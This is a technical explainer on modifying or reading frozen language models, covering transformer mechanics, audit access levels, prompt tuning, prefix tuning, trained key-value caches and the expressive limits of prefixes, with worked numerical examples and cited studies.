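# Prompt tuning, LoRA and linear probes: how to modify or read a frozen language model from the inside

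## What can be changed or read in a frozen model

Prompt tuning, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and linear probing are ways to change or read a language model after its training has finished. A language model is a mathematical function that predicts how a text continues, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. All three techniques leave the weights unchanged and train a small set of new numbers. Prompt tuning and LoRA change what the model does, for instance to make it better at sorting legal documents. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from the middle of the model's computation and predicts some property from them, such as the grammatical role of a word, without changing the model's behaviour.

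A *frozen model* is one whose original weights stay fixed while something small is trained alongside it. Freezing became attractive because models outgrew the hardware. In *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) recall that the largest transformer model in 2018, BERT Large, had 350 million weights, and that a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory could not train it on even one text of 512 tokens. Five years later the largest public models had 176 billion weights, about 500 times as many, while the memory of a single card had grown less than tenfold.

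### One input through a transformer

Before the model runs, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Paris is in" might become three tokens. The model's embedding matrix has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and the model starts by looking up the rows for these three. The length of a row, usually written d, is in the hundreds for small models and can reach the tens of thousands for large ones.

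These vectors are the first state of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who compare the stream to a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. A layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). With h for the stream as it enters the layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the layer as two additions:

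h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Since each part only adds its output to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original embeddings plus everything the layers have added so far. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 such layers. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part and can mostly be folded into the neighbouring matrices.

Attention carries information from one token position to another through several heads that run in parallel. At every position, each head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The head then takes the dot product of a position's query with the key of each position it can draw on, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the query. The softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to one, by raising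 e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

Suppose that at the token "in" the scaled scores are 2 for "Paris", 0 for "is" and 1 for "in". The attention weights are then 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head's weighted sum is (0.910, 0.335), which comes mostly from "Paris". A fourth matrix, W_O, maps this sum back to the width of the stream. If W_O leaves the sum unchanged and the stream at "in" was (2, 1), adding the two gives (2.910, 1.335).

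At each position, the MLP computes W₂ σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function, W₁ expands the vector (typically to four times its length) and W₂ returns it to its original length. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that the MLP takes in only the current position, whereas attention heads also take in all earlier ones.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the vocabulary held only "France", "Europe" and "Texas", with logits 2, 1 and 0, the model would give "France" a probability of 0.665, "Europe" 0.245 and "Texas" 0.090. The whole computation, from input tokens to probabilities, is called a *forward pass*. To produce longer text, a program picks a token from these probabilities,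 appends it to the input and runs the model again.

### Weights, activations, loss and gradients

The *weights*, also called parameters, are the entries of the matrices and of the vectors b₁ and b₂, and they are the same for every input. An *activation* is a vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position while processing a particular input. A three-token input to a model with 96 layers has 288 activations if we count only the residual stream at the end of each layer. The queries, keys, values and inner vectors of the MLPs are also activations.

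Training needs a measure of error, called the *loss*. For next-token prediction, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41, if the next token is "France", and 2.41 if it is "Texas".

The *gradient* measures how fast the loss rises as each number in the computation rises. For the logit of "France" it is 0.665 − 1 = −0.335, so raising this logit by 0.1 lowers the loss by roughly 0.03. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient for every activation and weight, working backwards through the layers. An optimizer then changes each trainable number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

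*Full fine-tuning* is further training in which all of the model's weights may change. It needs much more memory than the weights alone because training also stores values used to compute the updates. With the common optimizer Adam, as Lialin and colleagues explain, each byte of trainable weights needs another byte for its gradient and two more for running averages. A model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, and gradients and averages bring the total to 56 gigabytes, not counting activations. Lialin and colleagues estimate that, in practice, full fine-tuning needs 12 to 20 times as much memory as the weights.

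*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* (PEFT) avoids most of this by training only a small set of parameters. Lialin and colleagues use the term broadly to include methods that change a few of the model's existing weights. In the narrower sense that fits a frozen model, all the original weights stay fixed and only newly added parameters are trained.

Training a vector placed before the input still requires carrying the gradient from the loss back through all the frozen layers, even though the optimizer doesn't update their weights. Lialin and colleagues therefore credit both prompt tuning and LoRA with reducing memory and storage, but not backpropagation. A linear probe takes even less computation to train. Its loss is measured on its own predictions, and the gradient can stop at the probe because the activations it takes as input are fixed data.

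### White-box and black-box access

All of these methods require *white-box access*, which means being able to use a model's weights, activations and gradients, and not only its outputs. The term comes from security and software testing. Researchers who study AI audits, which are structured outside examinations of an AI system, have worked out what it means for neural networks.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as seeing some activations or the probabilities behind an output. With "de facto" white-box access, an auditor can have arbitrary processes run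 on the model but cannot copy its weights. The paper treats access to training data, source code and documentation as a separate category, called outside-the-box access.

Later papers define the access levels differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats them as cumulative, so white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, counts the training data as part of white-box access. Its grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and configuration files, but no internals. An auditor with "grey-box access" may therefore have seen activations under one scheme but only the deployment's records under another, so it is safer to ask which quantities the auditor could use.

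The most important disagreement for adapting models is about fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, and gradients, full activations and fine-tuning with one's own loss function as white-box access.

### Places of action, and reading versus writing

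A method can modify a forward pass at three places: the input vectors, the weights and the activations. A change at any of them alters later activations, so changing the activations does not distinguish one method from another. The place of action is the quantity that somebody sets directly, by hand or by training, not the later activations that change as a result.

It also matters whether one writes or only reads. To write is to change a number that the forward pass goes on to use, so that the output may differ. Reading means copying a number out and leaving the computation as it was. (Elhage and colleagues use the same two verbs for the layers, which read from the residual stream and write to it. Here they describe what a person does to the model.)

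Prompt tuning changes the input by placing a soft prompt, a sequence of trained vectors that need not match any real word, before the embedded text. LoRA modifies the weights by adding the product BA of two small trained matrices to a frozen matrix W, so that the layer computes with W + BA. A linear probe reads activations and predicts a property from them. A steering vector is added to activations during the forward pass to change the model's behaviour.

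The border between input vectors and activations is partly a convention, since the embedded input is also the first state of the residual stream. Still, a soft prompt adds extra positions, whereas a steering vector changes the stream at positions the text already occupies. Reading and writing are easier to separate, because a probe doesn't change the forward pass that produces an answer, even if an operator uses the probe's prediction to block that answer.

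Charnock and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between reading and changing a model, based on level of access. They list observing embeddings and inner activations under grey-box access, and viewing and changing the model's internal states under white-box access. On their scale, training a probe can require less access than using a steering vector.

### A hosted service and a written prompt

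Many organisations adapt models that they cannot inspect. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes one service for doing this. The customer uploads a file of example conversations, at least ten and preferably hundreds or more, and may set the batch size, the number of passes through the data and a multiplier for the size of the update steps. Microsoft then trains the model with LoRA on its own servers. The customer gets loss and accuracy figures, versions of the model saved during training, and a finished model to query. The available models include several from OpenAI whose weights are not public. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar service, where the customer can choose an "adapter size" that influences the number of trainable parameters and receives a name and an address for the tuned model.

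Training sets the adapter's matrices, which are added to the model's weights, so it counts as writing to the weights no matter who starts it. The level of access is harder to classify. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an example of running an algorithm on a model's parameters from outside, but add that auditors would need more flexible interfaces. Such a service runs one process chosen by the provider, so it falls well short of what they call de facto white-box access, which allows arbitrary processes. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access.

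LoRA requires white-box access for whoever runs the training. Here that is the provider, who uses the weights and computes the gradients. The customer doesn't need this access and influences the result through the examples and a few settings. However, the customer could not train a linear probe from the loss figures and saved versions that Microsoft describes, because a probe needs activations.

Some services give customers more control over training. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a training service for models with public weights, customers write the loss function and decide when to apply each update, while the company's machines compute the gradients. Customers can also download the trained weights. Charnock and colleagues classify a custom loss function as white-box access. Because the original weights are also public, a customer with enough hardware could do all the training without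 the service. For closed models, access depends on the provider's policy and can end. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and its remaining active customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

By the rule above, a written prompt acts on the input, even though it also changes activations. Typing "Answer in French" before a question changes the activations at every later position, often with a large effect on the output, and requires only black-box access. The writer chooses the tokens, the model looks up their rows in the embedding matrix, and the activations change as a result.

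A written prompt can put only certain vectors at the model's input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position can hold one of 50,000 vectors, which are the rows of the embedding matrix. A soft prompt can hold any vector at each position. If d, the length of each vector, is 4,096, training can adjust 4,096 numbers independently, and the result will almost never match a row of the embedding matrix. A person can look for a better written prompt by trying different wordings and comparing the outputs. Training a soft prompt by gradient descent requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vectors, and a text interface neither returns that gradient nor accepts the trained vectors.

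## Prompt tuning and prefix tuning

Prompt tuning trains a soft prompt by gradient descent without changing the model's weights. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced it in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* to let one frozen model serve many tasks. They used T5, a family of Google models in which one stack of layers (the encoder) processes the input text and a second (the decoder) generates the answer. T5 handles every task by generating text, so it classifies a film review, for example, by producing the word "positive" or "negative".

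### Training a soft prompt

Before training, one chooses a prompt length p and fills a matrix P with p rows of starting values. Each row has d numbers, the same length as the model's embedding vectors. A training step then goes like this:

1. The model looks up the embeddings of the n tokens in a training example. They form a matrix X with n rows and d columns.
2. The program puts P in front of X. The combined matrix [P; X] has p + n rows.
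3. The frozen model runs on [P; X] as if every row came from an ordinary token, and gives some probability to the correct answer Y.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss back through the frozen layers to the input.
5. The optimizer updates P and nothing else.

Training therefore adjusts P to maximise Pr(Y | [P; X]) over many examples while the model's weights stay fixed. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.3, an entry of P with value 0.20 and a loss gradient of −0.5 moves to 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. Lester and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.3, but with an optimizer that rescales the gradients first. They trained for up to 30,000 steps of 32 examples each. The finished P then goes in front of every new input for that task.

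P contains p × d numbers. In the largest T5 model d is 4,096, so a prompt of five vectors has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 parameters, against 11.1 billion frozen weights. The standard setting in the paper was 100 vectors, which gives these counts for the five sizes of T5:

| T5 model | Frozen weights | d | Parameters in 100 vectors | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 77 million | 512 | 51,200 | 0.066% |
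| Base | 248 million | 768 | 76,800 | 0.031% |
| Large | 783 million | 1,024 | 102,400 | 0.013% |
| XL | 2.8 billion | 2,048 | 204,800 | 0.007% |
| XXL | 11.1 billion | 4,096 | 409,600 | 0.004% |

At four bytes per number, a 100-vector prompt for the XXL model takes up 1.6 megabytes, compared with about 45 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned copy. A server can also process inputs for different tasks in the same batch, because each input is combined with its own task's prompt and the model's weights are the same for all of them.

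### The SuperGLUE experiment

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English comprehension tasks. They trained a separate prompt for each task and compared the results with full fine-tuning, either on each task separately or on all eight together. Prompt tuning did worse than both on the smaller models, but the gap shrank as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, it matched joint fine-tuning, the stronger baseline. Prompt tuning also beat written prompts by a wide margin. T5 Large with a soft prompt scored higher than a GPT-3 model over 220 times its size that was given a few worked examples in its input.

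The results date from 2021, when 11 billion parameters was large for a language model. The comparison looks fair in the effort spent on each method, since the search for good settings took 40 trials for prompt tuning and 37 for single-task fine-tuning. The scores may be slightly high, because the paper reports them on the same development data used to decide when to stop training. Most SuperGLUE answers are a single word or a short phrase, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer writing.

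Prompt length made a large difference for most model sizes. One vector was usually too few, and going past 20 brought only small gains. The XXL model did well even with a single vector of 4,096 trained numbers. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes measuring how far a model is from a behaviour by the number of trained vectors it needs before it shows that behaviour.

Lester and colleagues also compared prompts that started from random numbers, the embeddings of common words, or the embeddings of the task's answer labels, such as "positive" and "negative". On the small models, labels worked best and random numbers worst. These differences disappeared at XXL, the largest size.

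Prompt tuning's results also depended on how the frozen model had originally been trained. T5 was trained to fill gaps in a text, with marker tokens showing where the gaps were, and every answer it learned to write began with a marker. Full fine-tuning easily removes this tendency, but a soft prompt has to work around it. With the original T5, only two of the five sizes gave good results, and on many tasks the middle sizes never produced a valid label and scored zero. The researchers fixed this by training T5 further on ordinary text continuation for up to 100,000 steps, a tenth of its original training. They had to do this only once, and could then use the same frozen model for every task.

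### Transfer to other datasets

A method with so few parameters might be less prone to memorising quirks of its training data. To test this, Lester and colleagues trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and then evaluated on six other question-answering datasets without further training. On SQuAD itself, prompt tuning had an F1 score of 94.8 and full fine-tuning 94.9 (F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one). On TextbookQA, one of the six other datasets, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3.

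Prompt tuning leads by 2.0 points on average across the six datasets, but it has no average lead without TextbookQA, where the gap is 12.5 points. On the other five datasets, the difference ranges from 1.2 points in favour of prompt tuning to 1.8 points against it.

A second test used two datasets for detecting paraphrases, one of question pairs from the website Quora (QQP) and one of sentence pairs from the news (MRPC). After training on the Quora pairs, prompt tuning reached 76.3 per cent accuracy on the news pairs, against 73.1 for full fine-tuning. When the methods were trained on the news pairs and tested on the Quora pairs, they were nearly level. Prompt tuning had higher accuracy (75.4 against 74.9 per cent) but lower F1 (69.7 against 70.9). So there is some evidence that prompts transfer better, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the pair of datasets.

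### Prefix tuning

Shortly before this work, *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) proposed training keys and values directly, with a separate set at every attention layer. Prompt tuning trains only the vectors at the input, and the frozen layers compute keys and values from them, just as they do for real tokens. Prefix tuning does not use the frozen matrices W_K and W_V at the extra positions. The tokens of the actual text attend to the trained keys and values as if they belonged to earlier tokens.

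The attention head in the previous section gave scores of 2, 0 and 1 to "Paris", "is" and "in" and produced the output (0.910, 0.335). If training adds one prefix position whose key gets a score of 2 and whose value is (0, 2), the attention weights become 0.399 for the prefix, 0.399 for "Paris", 0.054 for "is" and 0.147 for "in", and the output changes to (0.546, 1.000). Training can adjust each layer independently in this way.

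Prefix tuning takes more parameters than prompt tuning. GPT-2 Medium, one of the models in the paper, has 24 layers with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, so one prefix position holds 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. A soft prompt vector for the same model holds 1,024. Five prefix positions hold 245,760 parameters, equal to 0.07 per cent of the model's 345 million weights.

It also gives more expressive power. In a model that processes text from left to right, nothing comes before the soft prompt, so its keys and values are the same for every input. One could compute them once, store them and use them as a prefix. Every soft prompt therefore corresponds to some prefix, while most prefixes correspond to no soft prompt. Written prompts are more limited still. Li and Liang give the same ordering. (T5's encoder is a different case, because its positions attend in both directions. There the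 prompt's activations in later layers do change with the input, which Lester and colleagues count in favour of their method.)

The extra power made a clear difference on GPT-2 Medium. When the task was to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences, prefix tuning scored 69.7 on BLEU, which compares the wording with human-written references. Full fine-tuning scored 68.2, and the best score when Li and Liang trained only the input vectors was 62.2. This fits with the SuperGLUE results, where training only at the input was also too weak for small models. Prefix tuning fell behind full fine-tuning on a harder task, summarising news articles. Full fine-tuning scored 37.25 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference, while prefix tuning scored 35.05 with 0.1 per cent of the parameters and 36.05 with 2 per cent.

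Prefixes were harder to train than soft prompts. Updating the keys and values directly made training unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller matrix together with a neural network that expanded it into the full prefix. After training, they kept only the prefix.

Li and Liang also found that prefix tuning transferred better to new topics than full fine-tuning. On WebNLG, where the model describes facts from an encyclopedia, GPT-2 Medium with a prefix scored 45.6 BLEU on categories absent from the training data, compared with 27.7 for full fine-tuning. On GPT-2 Large the lead fell to 4.6 points. Adapters, which are small trained layers between the frozen ones, did about as well as prefixes. The benefit may therefore come from keeping the original weights, regardless of where the new parameters are added, though they leave the reason open.

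### Trained caches for long documents

Recent work also uses prefix tuning to replace long documents. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier positions so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store, the *key-value cache*, grows in proportion to the length of the text. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this growth on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Lengthening the input from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens cut the number of tokens that one graphics card could produce per second by a factor of 77.

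Their solution is to train a much smaller cache, a *cartridge*, once for each document or collection and load it whenever somebody asks about that text. A cartridge is a prefix in Li and Liang's sense, with p trained keys and values at every layer. Eyuboglu and colleagues avoid the extra neural network by starting from the model's real keys and values for the first p tokens of the document. On LongHealth, a test about long patient records, a cartridge that started from random numbers reached 29.9 per cent accuracy, and one that started from the document reached 55.3 per cent.

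The obvious training objective is to predict the next token of the document. It produced cartridges that could recite the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but that did poorly on other kinds of question. The researchers therefore had the model write questions and answers about short chunks of the document and trained the cartridge on these conversations. For each conversation x, written from a chunk c, the objective is to minimise

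Σᵢ KL( F(· | c, x₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ F_Z(· | x₍<ᵢ₎) )

Here F gives the frozen model's probabilities for the next token when the chunk is in its input, and F_Z gives them when the model has only the cartridge Z. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the second probabilities are from the first and is zero when they agree. If the model with the chunk gives "France", "Europe" and "Texas" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the model with the cartridge gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence at that token is 0.068. Training changes only Z.

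On average across the benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of putting the document in the input while using 38.6 times less memory. The reduction ranged from about 10 times on LongHealth to 100 times on questions about research papers. The method also worked on a 484,000-token textbook, far longer than the model's 128,000-token input limit. Training one full-quality cartridge takes around half an hour on eight high-end graphics cards, so the method is worthwhile only when many questions concern the same text.

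Eyuboglu and colleagues also compared cartridges with LoRA adapters that used the same amount of memory and were trained the same way. Cartridges answered questions about the documents better, with a best LongHealth score of 55.6 per cent against 47.25 for LoRA. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge unrelated to the documents, the largest LoRA adapter lowered accuracy to 45.3 per cent, while cartridges stayed between 54.3 and 54.7 at all sizes. The paper gives LoRA's starting accuracy as 54.7 per cent in the main text but 60.0 in the appendix. The largest adapter also had a rank of 1,632, far higher than usual, so the comparison is mainly evidence against using LoRA to store whole documents.

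A cartridge can damage the model's other abilities even if its score is stable across sizes. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Cartridges++*, found that cartridges disturb answers to unrelated questions more than the full document does. Models with a cartridge lost general knowledge, followed instructions less well and sometimes cited the document in unrelated answers. This happens because every training example concerns the document. Devoting 1 to 5 per cent of the training to general questions, with the model's own answers without a cartridge as the target, removed much of the damage. An alternative is a router that uses the cartridge only for questions that resemble the cartridge's training questions. The router chose correctly for over 90 per cent of questions.

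Cartridges are also difficult to combine. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained cartridges and found that the model could use both. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) combined twenty, one for each patient in LongHealth. Accuracy was 73.6 per cent with only the relevant cartridge loaded, but fell to 26.0 per cent with all twenty, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. When they trained the cartridges jointly, adding some irrelevant ones to a quarter of the examples, accuracy with all twenty loaded rose to 77.8 per cent.

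How far a document can be compressed depends on its content. Hardalov and colleagues tested this with the correct cartridge loaded each time. At 100-fold compression, answers about technical support notes scored 74.7 per cent, as good as with the full text, while accuracy on LongHealth fell from 87.4 to 77.3 per cent. On company earnings reports full of tables, accuracy fell from 66.8 per cent to 62.7 per cent at twofold compression and to 23.0 per cent at 100-fold.

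### Reading a soft prompt as text

Lester and colleagues looked for words in trained soft prompts by listing, for each vector, the five vocabulary tokens whose embeddings pointed in the most similar direction. The tokens in each list were related. One list contained "technology" in several forms, and another contained "entirely", "completely" and "totally". Random vectors produced no such clusters. The task's answer labels often appeared among the nearest tokens too, even in prompts that had started from random numbers. Read in order, though, the nearest tokens didn't form instructions or any other meaningful text.

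In a 2022 study by Khashabi and colleagues, the words closest to a working soft prompt were uninformative about its task and sometimes contradicted it, according to *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026).

In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) set two requirements for reading a soft prompt as words. The reading is faithful if the words have the same effect on the model as the vectors, and scrutable if a person can understand them. Soft prompts met neither requirement. Those trained for a yes-or-no question task read as a jumble of "yes" and Romanian words, and replacing the vectors with the nearest words lost the whole gain in performance.

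Patel and colleagues then tried to train for readability directly, using a method that searches for prompts made of real words. They rewarded prompts for accuracy on film reviews and for being probable English, as judged by a larger language model. Without the second reward, the best five-word prompt reached 81 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 71 per cent when the second reward had a small weight, and to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when it was the only reward. They conclude that there is a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance, but their evidence is narrower, because the experiment used small GPT-2 models and prompts that were already words. The more "probable" prompts, such as "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", weren't really more readable either.

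At least one counterexample comes from models that process images as well as text. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), replacing each trained vector with its nearest word or image patch kept most of the improvement. The vectors came to resemble pictures of the object to find when the query didn't name it, and worked as general instructions when it did.

Kongsomjit and colleagues trained a second copy of the model to translate soft prompts into descriptions, instead of looking up the nearest words. Its training data paired soft prompts for 539 tasks with the tasks' written instructions. On new tasks, the translations were fluent and often roughly right. When used as prompts in place of the vectors, the translations kept 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13 per cent for an earlier method. The original human-written instructions did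 only somewhat better, so most of the loss comes from what a short task description leaves out. The translator cannot supply what is missing because its training examples describe only the tasks, not how the soft prompts get the model to solve them.

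## What a trained prompt can and cannot do

A trained prompt can affect the text that follows it only through attention, because the MLPs work on each position separately. The arithmetic of a single attention head therefore limits what a prompt can achieve. Researchers disagree about how much this limit matters in deep models.

### The effect on one attention head

Take one head at one position in the text. Its query gives a scaled score sⱼ to each text position j and a score rₖ to each prefix position k. The values at these positions are vⱼ and uₖ. Let C be the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the text and R the sum of exp(rₖ) over the prefix. Without the prefix, the head's output is

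o = Σⱼ (exp(sⱼ) / C) vⱼ

The prefix adds R to the denominator of the softmax and leaves the numerators for the text unchanged. Each text position's weight becomes exp(sⱼ) / (C + R), which is its old weight multiplied by C / (C + R). If α = R / (C + R) is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, the new output is

o′ = (1 − α) o + Σₖ αₖ uₖ

where αₖ = exp(rₖ) / (C + R), and the αₖ add up to α.

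Suppose the head gives two text tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that o = (0.6, 0.4). If a prefix position with value (2, 2) then receives half of the attention, the text weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2, but their ratio is still 1.5. The output is 0.5 × (0.6, 0.4) + 0.5 × (2, 2) = (1.3, 1.2). The share α depends on the query, so it differs between positions. At another position with the same text weights, where the prefix receives only a tenth of the attention, the output is (0.74, 0.56).

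He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, used this way of writing the output to compare prefixes with adapter layers. With h for the vector to be changed and x for the input to the attention head, the two updates are:

adapter: h ← h + ReLU(h W_down) W_up

prefix: h ← (1 − λ) h + λ softmax(x W_q P_kᵀ) P_v

Here λ is the share called α above, P_k and P_v hold the trained keys and values, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both the adapter and the prefix use one trained matrix to compare a vector with a set of learned directions, apply a nonlinear function to the results, and use a second trained matrix to convert the output into a change to h. The main difference is that an adapter adds its change to h without shrinking it, whereas a prefix has to shrink h to add anything.

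A method can add a prefix without shrinking the attention weights on the text. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), LLaMA-Adapter computes one softmax over the text and another over the prefix, so the text weights keep their original size. It multiplies the prefix's contribution by tanh(g), where g is a trained number that starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

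### Existing skills and new ones

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) uses the same equation to argue that a prefix can bring out skills a model already has but may be unable to teach it new ones. In the layer where it acts, a prefix cannot change how much attention a head gives one text token relative to another; it can only shift the head's output towards the prefix's own value vectors. One prefix position shifts the output in one fixed direction, and p positions shift it within a space of at most p dimensions.

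In practice, the prefixes didn't use even that much freedom. Petrov and colleagues found that attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so a long prefix added almost the same vector each time. In their version of prefix tuning, the frozen matrices compute both the key and the value from one trained vector. They suspect that producing a key that draws attention competes with producing a value that points in a useful direction.

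The argument was tested on small transformers that sorted and edited lists of digits. The first, with one layer and one head, had learned to put ten digits in ascending order with 91 per cent accuracy. For descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy, while a prefix of one position reached 0. The attention weights show that the prefix failed because it left the head attending first to the smallest digits, whereas full fine-tuning reversed that order.

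A second model had learned four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so its accuracy on each was about 25 per cent. A prefix of one position raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90 and 98 per cent. Petrov and colleagues think the attention heads work on all four tasks in parallel, and that the vector from the prefix shifts the MLP towards one of the answers. In support, they found that the activations at the last input position formed separate clusters for the four tasks with the prefixes in place, but not without them.

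Prefixes could also combine skills. With a prefix, a deeper model that could already do the same four tasks learned to sort in ascending order and then add one, with 93 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was only 1 per cent on a counting task, in which each digit is replaced by the number of times it occurs (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1). A LoRA adapter with the same number of parameters as a prefix of twelve positions reached 92 per cent on that task, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain the prefix's failure.

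Another result in the same paper seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it depends on a transformer built for the purpose. Petrov and colleagues designed it so that a single soft prompt vector can fix the answer to every possible one-token question. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign answers to questions. A one-token written prompt can select at most three of them, while one trained vector can select any of the 27. The construction works because the vector contains a table of answers and the model's weights only look up the right entry, which requires no new attention pattern. Ordinary language models don't work like this, so the result shows that some frozen model could follow any soft prompt, but it is weak evidence about the frozen models people have.

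The gap in expressiveness between prefixes and full fine-tuning is also less clear than it first seemed. An early abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* called prefixes "strictly less expressive", but the April 2024 version says "potentially less expressive". One case in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* supports the milder wording. When the text has only one token, the softmax always gives it an attention weight of 1, so a standard head can only multiply the token's vector by a matrix and add a constant. With a prefix, the token's share of attention depends on the token itself, so the output can be a nonlinear function of its vector, which no change to the head's weights alone could produce.

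### Attention in deep models

The equation covers one layer and assumes that the text activations entering it stay the same. Petrov and colleagues note that a prefix in one layer can change the attention pattern in the next. Suppose the first layer's outputs at two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a query in the second layer scores each output by its first number. The scores are 1 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Now add a prefix in the first layer, with value (2, 0), that takes a tenth of the attention at the first position and nine tenths at the second. The outputs become (1.1, 0) and (1.8, 0.1). If the query stays the same, the weights become 0.33 and 0.67, so the second position now gets more attention than the first. Petrov and colleagues still expect prefixes to be weaker than full fine-tuning, because a prefix cannot alter how the second layer matches queries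 with keys. They also acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, looked at larger models and agreed that prefix tuning does badly on them, but concluded that fixed attention patterns are the wrong explanation. After training on one example for each possible answer, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters scored 21.3 per cent on questions about dates with a prefix and 67.4 per cent with LoRA. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the scores were 52.0 and 61.4. But when they removed the prefix positions from the final layer's attention weights and rescaled the rest, the pattern over the text differed clearly from the original model's.

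The direct evidence is limited, since the attention maps come from one example in each of two datasets. A second test compared activations in the 18th layer of the Qwen model before and after tuning, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical representations. Similarity was 0.88 with 16 prefix positions, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA. However, activations can change even where attention weights don't. Still, both findings are what one would expect from the effect of one layer on the next, and neither conflicts with the equation for a single head. They make it hard to attribute poor results in deep models to an inability to move attention.

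Wang, Chen and colleagues favour the explanation that the prefix and the text compete for the same attention. If every position gets the same score, 32 prefix positions take half the attention when the text has 32 tokens, and about 1 per cent when it has 3,200. A prefix much longer than the input can therefore leave the input with little influence, while a much shorter one has little effect. This fits earlier results from Li and Liang, which improved with prefix length up to 10 positions for turning tables into text and 200 for summaries, then declined slightly.

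Written prompts have a similar problem in theory. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed transformer, a written prompt that is long enough relative to the answer makes that answer almost equally probable for all questions of the same length that end in the same token. When the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the average loss per token. Yu and colleagues advise keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. Their theorems don't carry over directly to soft prompts, and they contrast them with proofs that soft prompts can memorise any finite dataset under suitable conditions.

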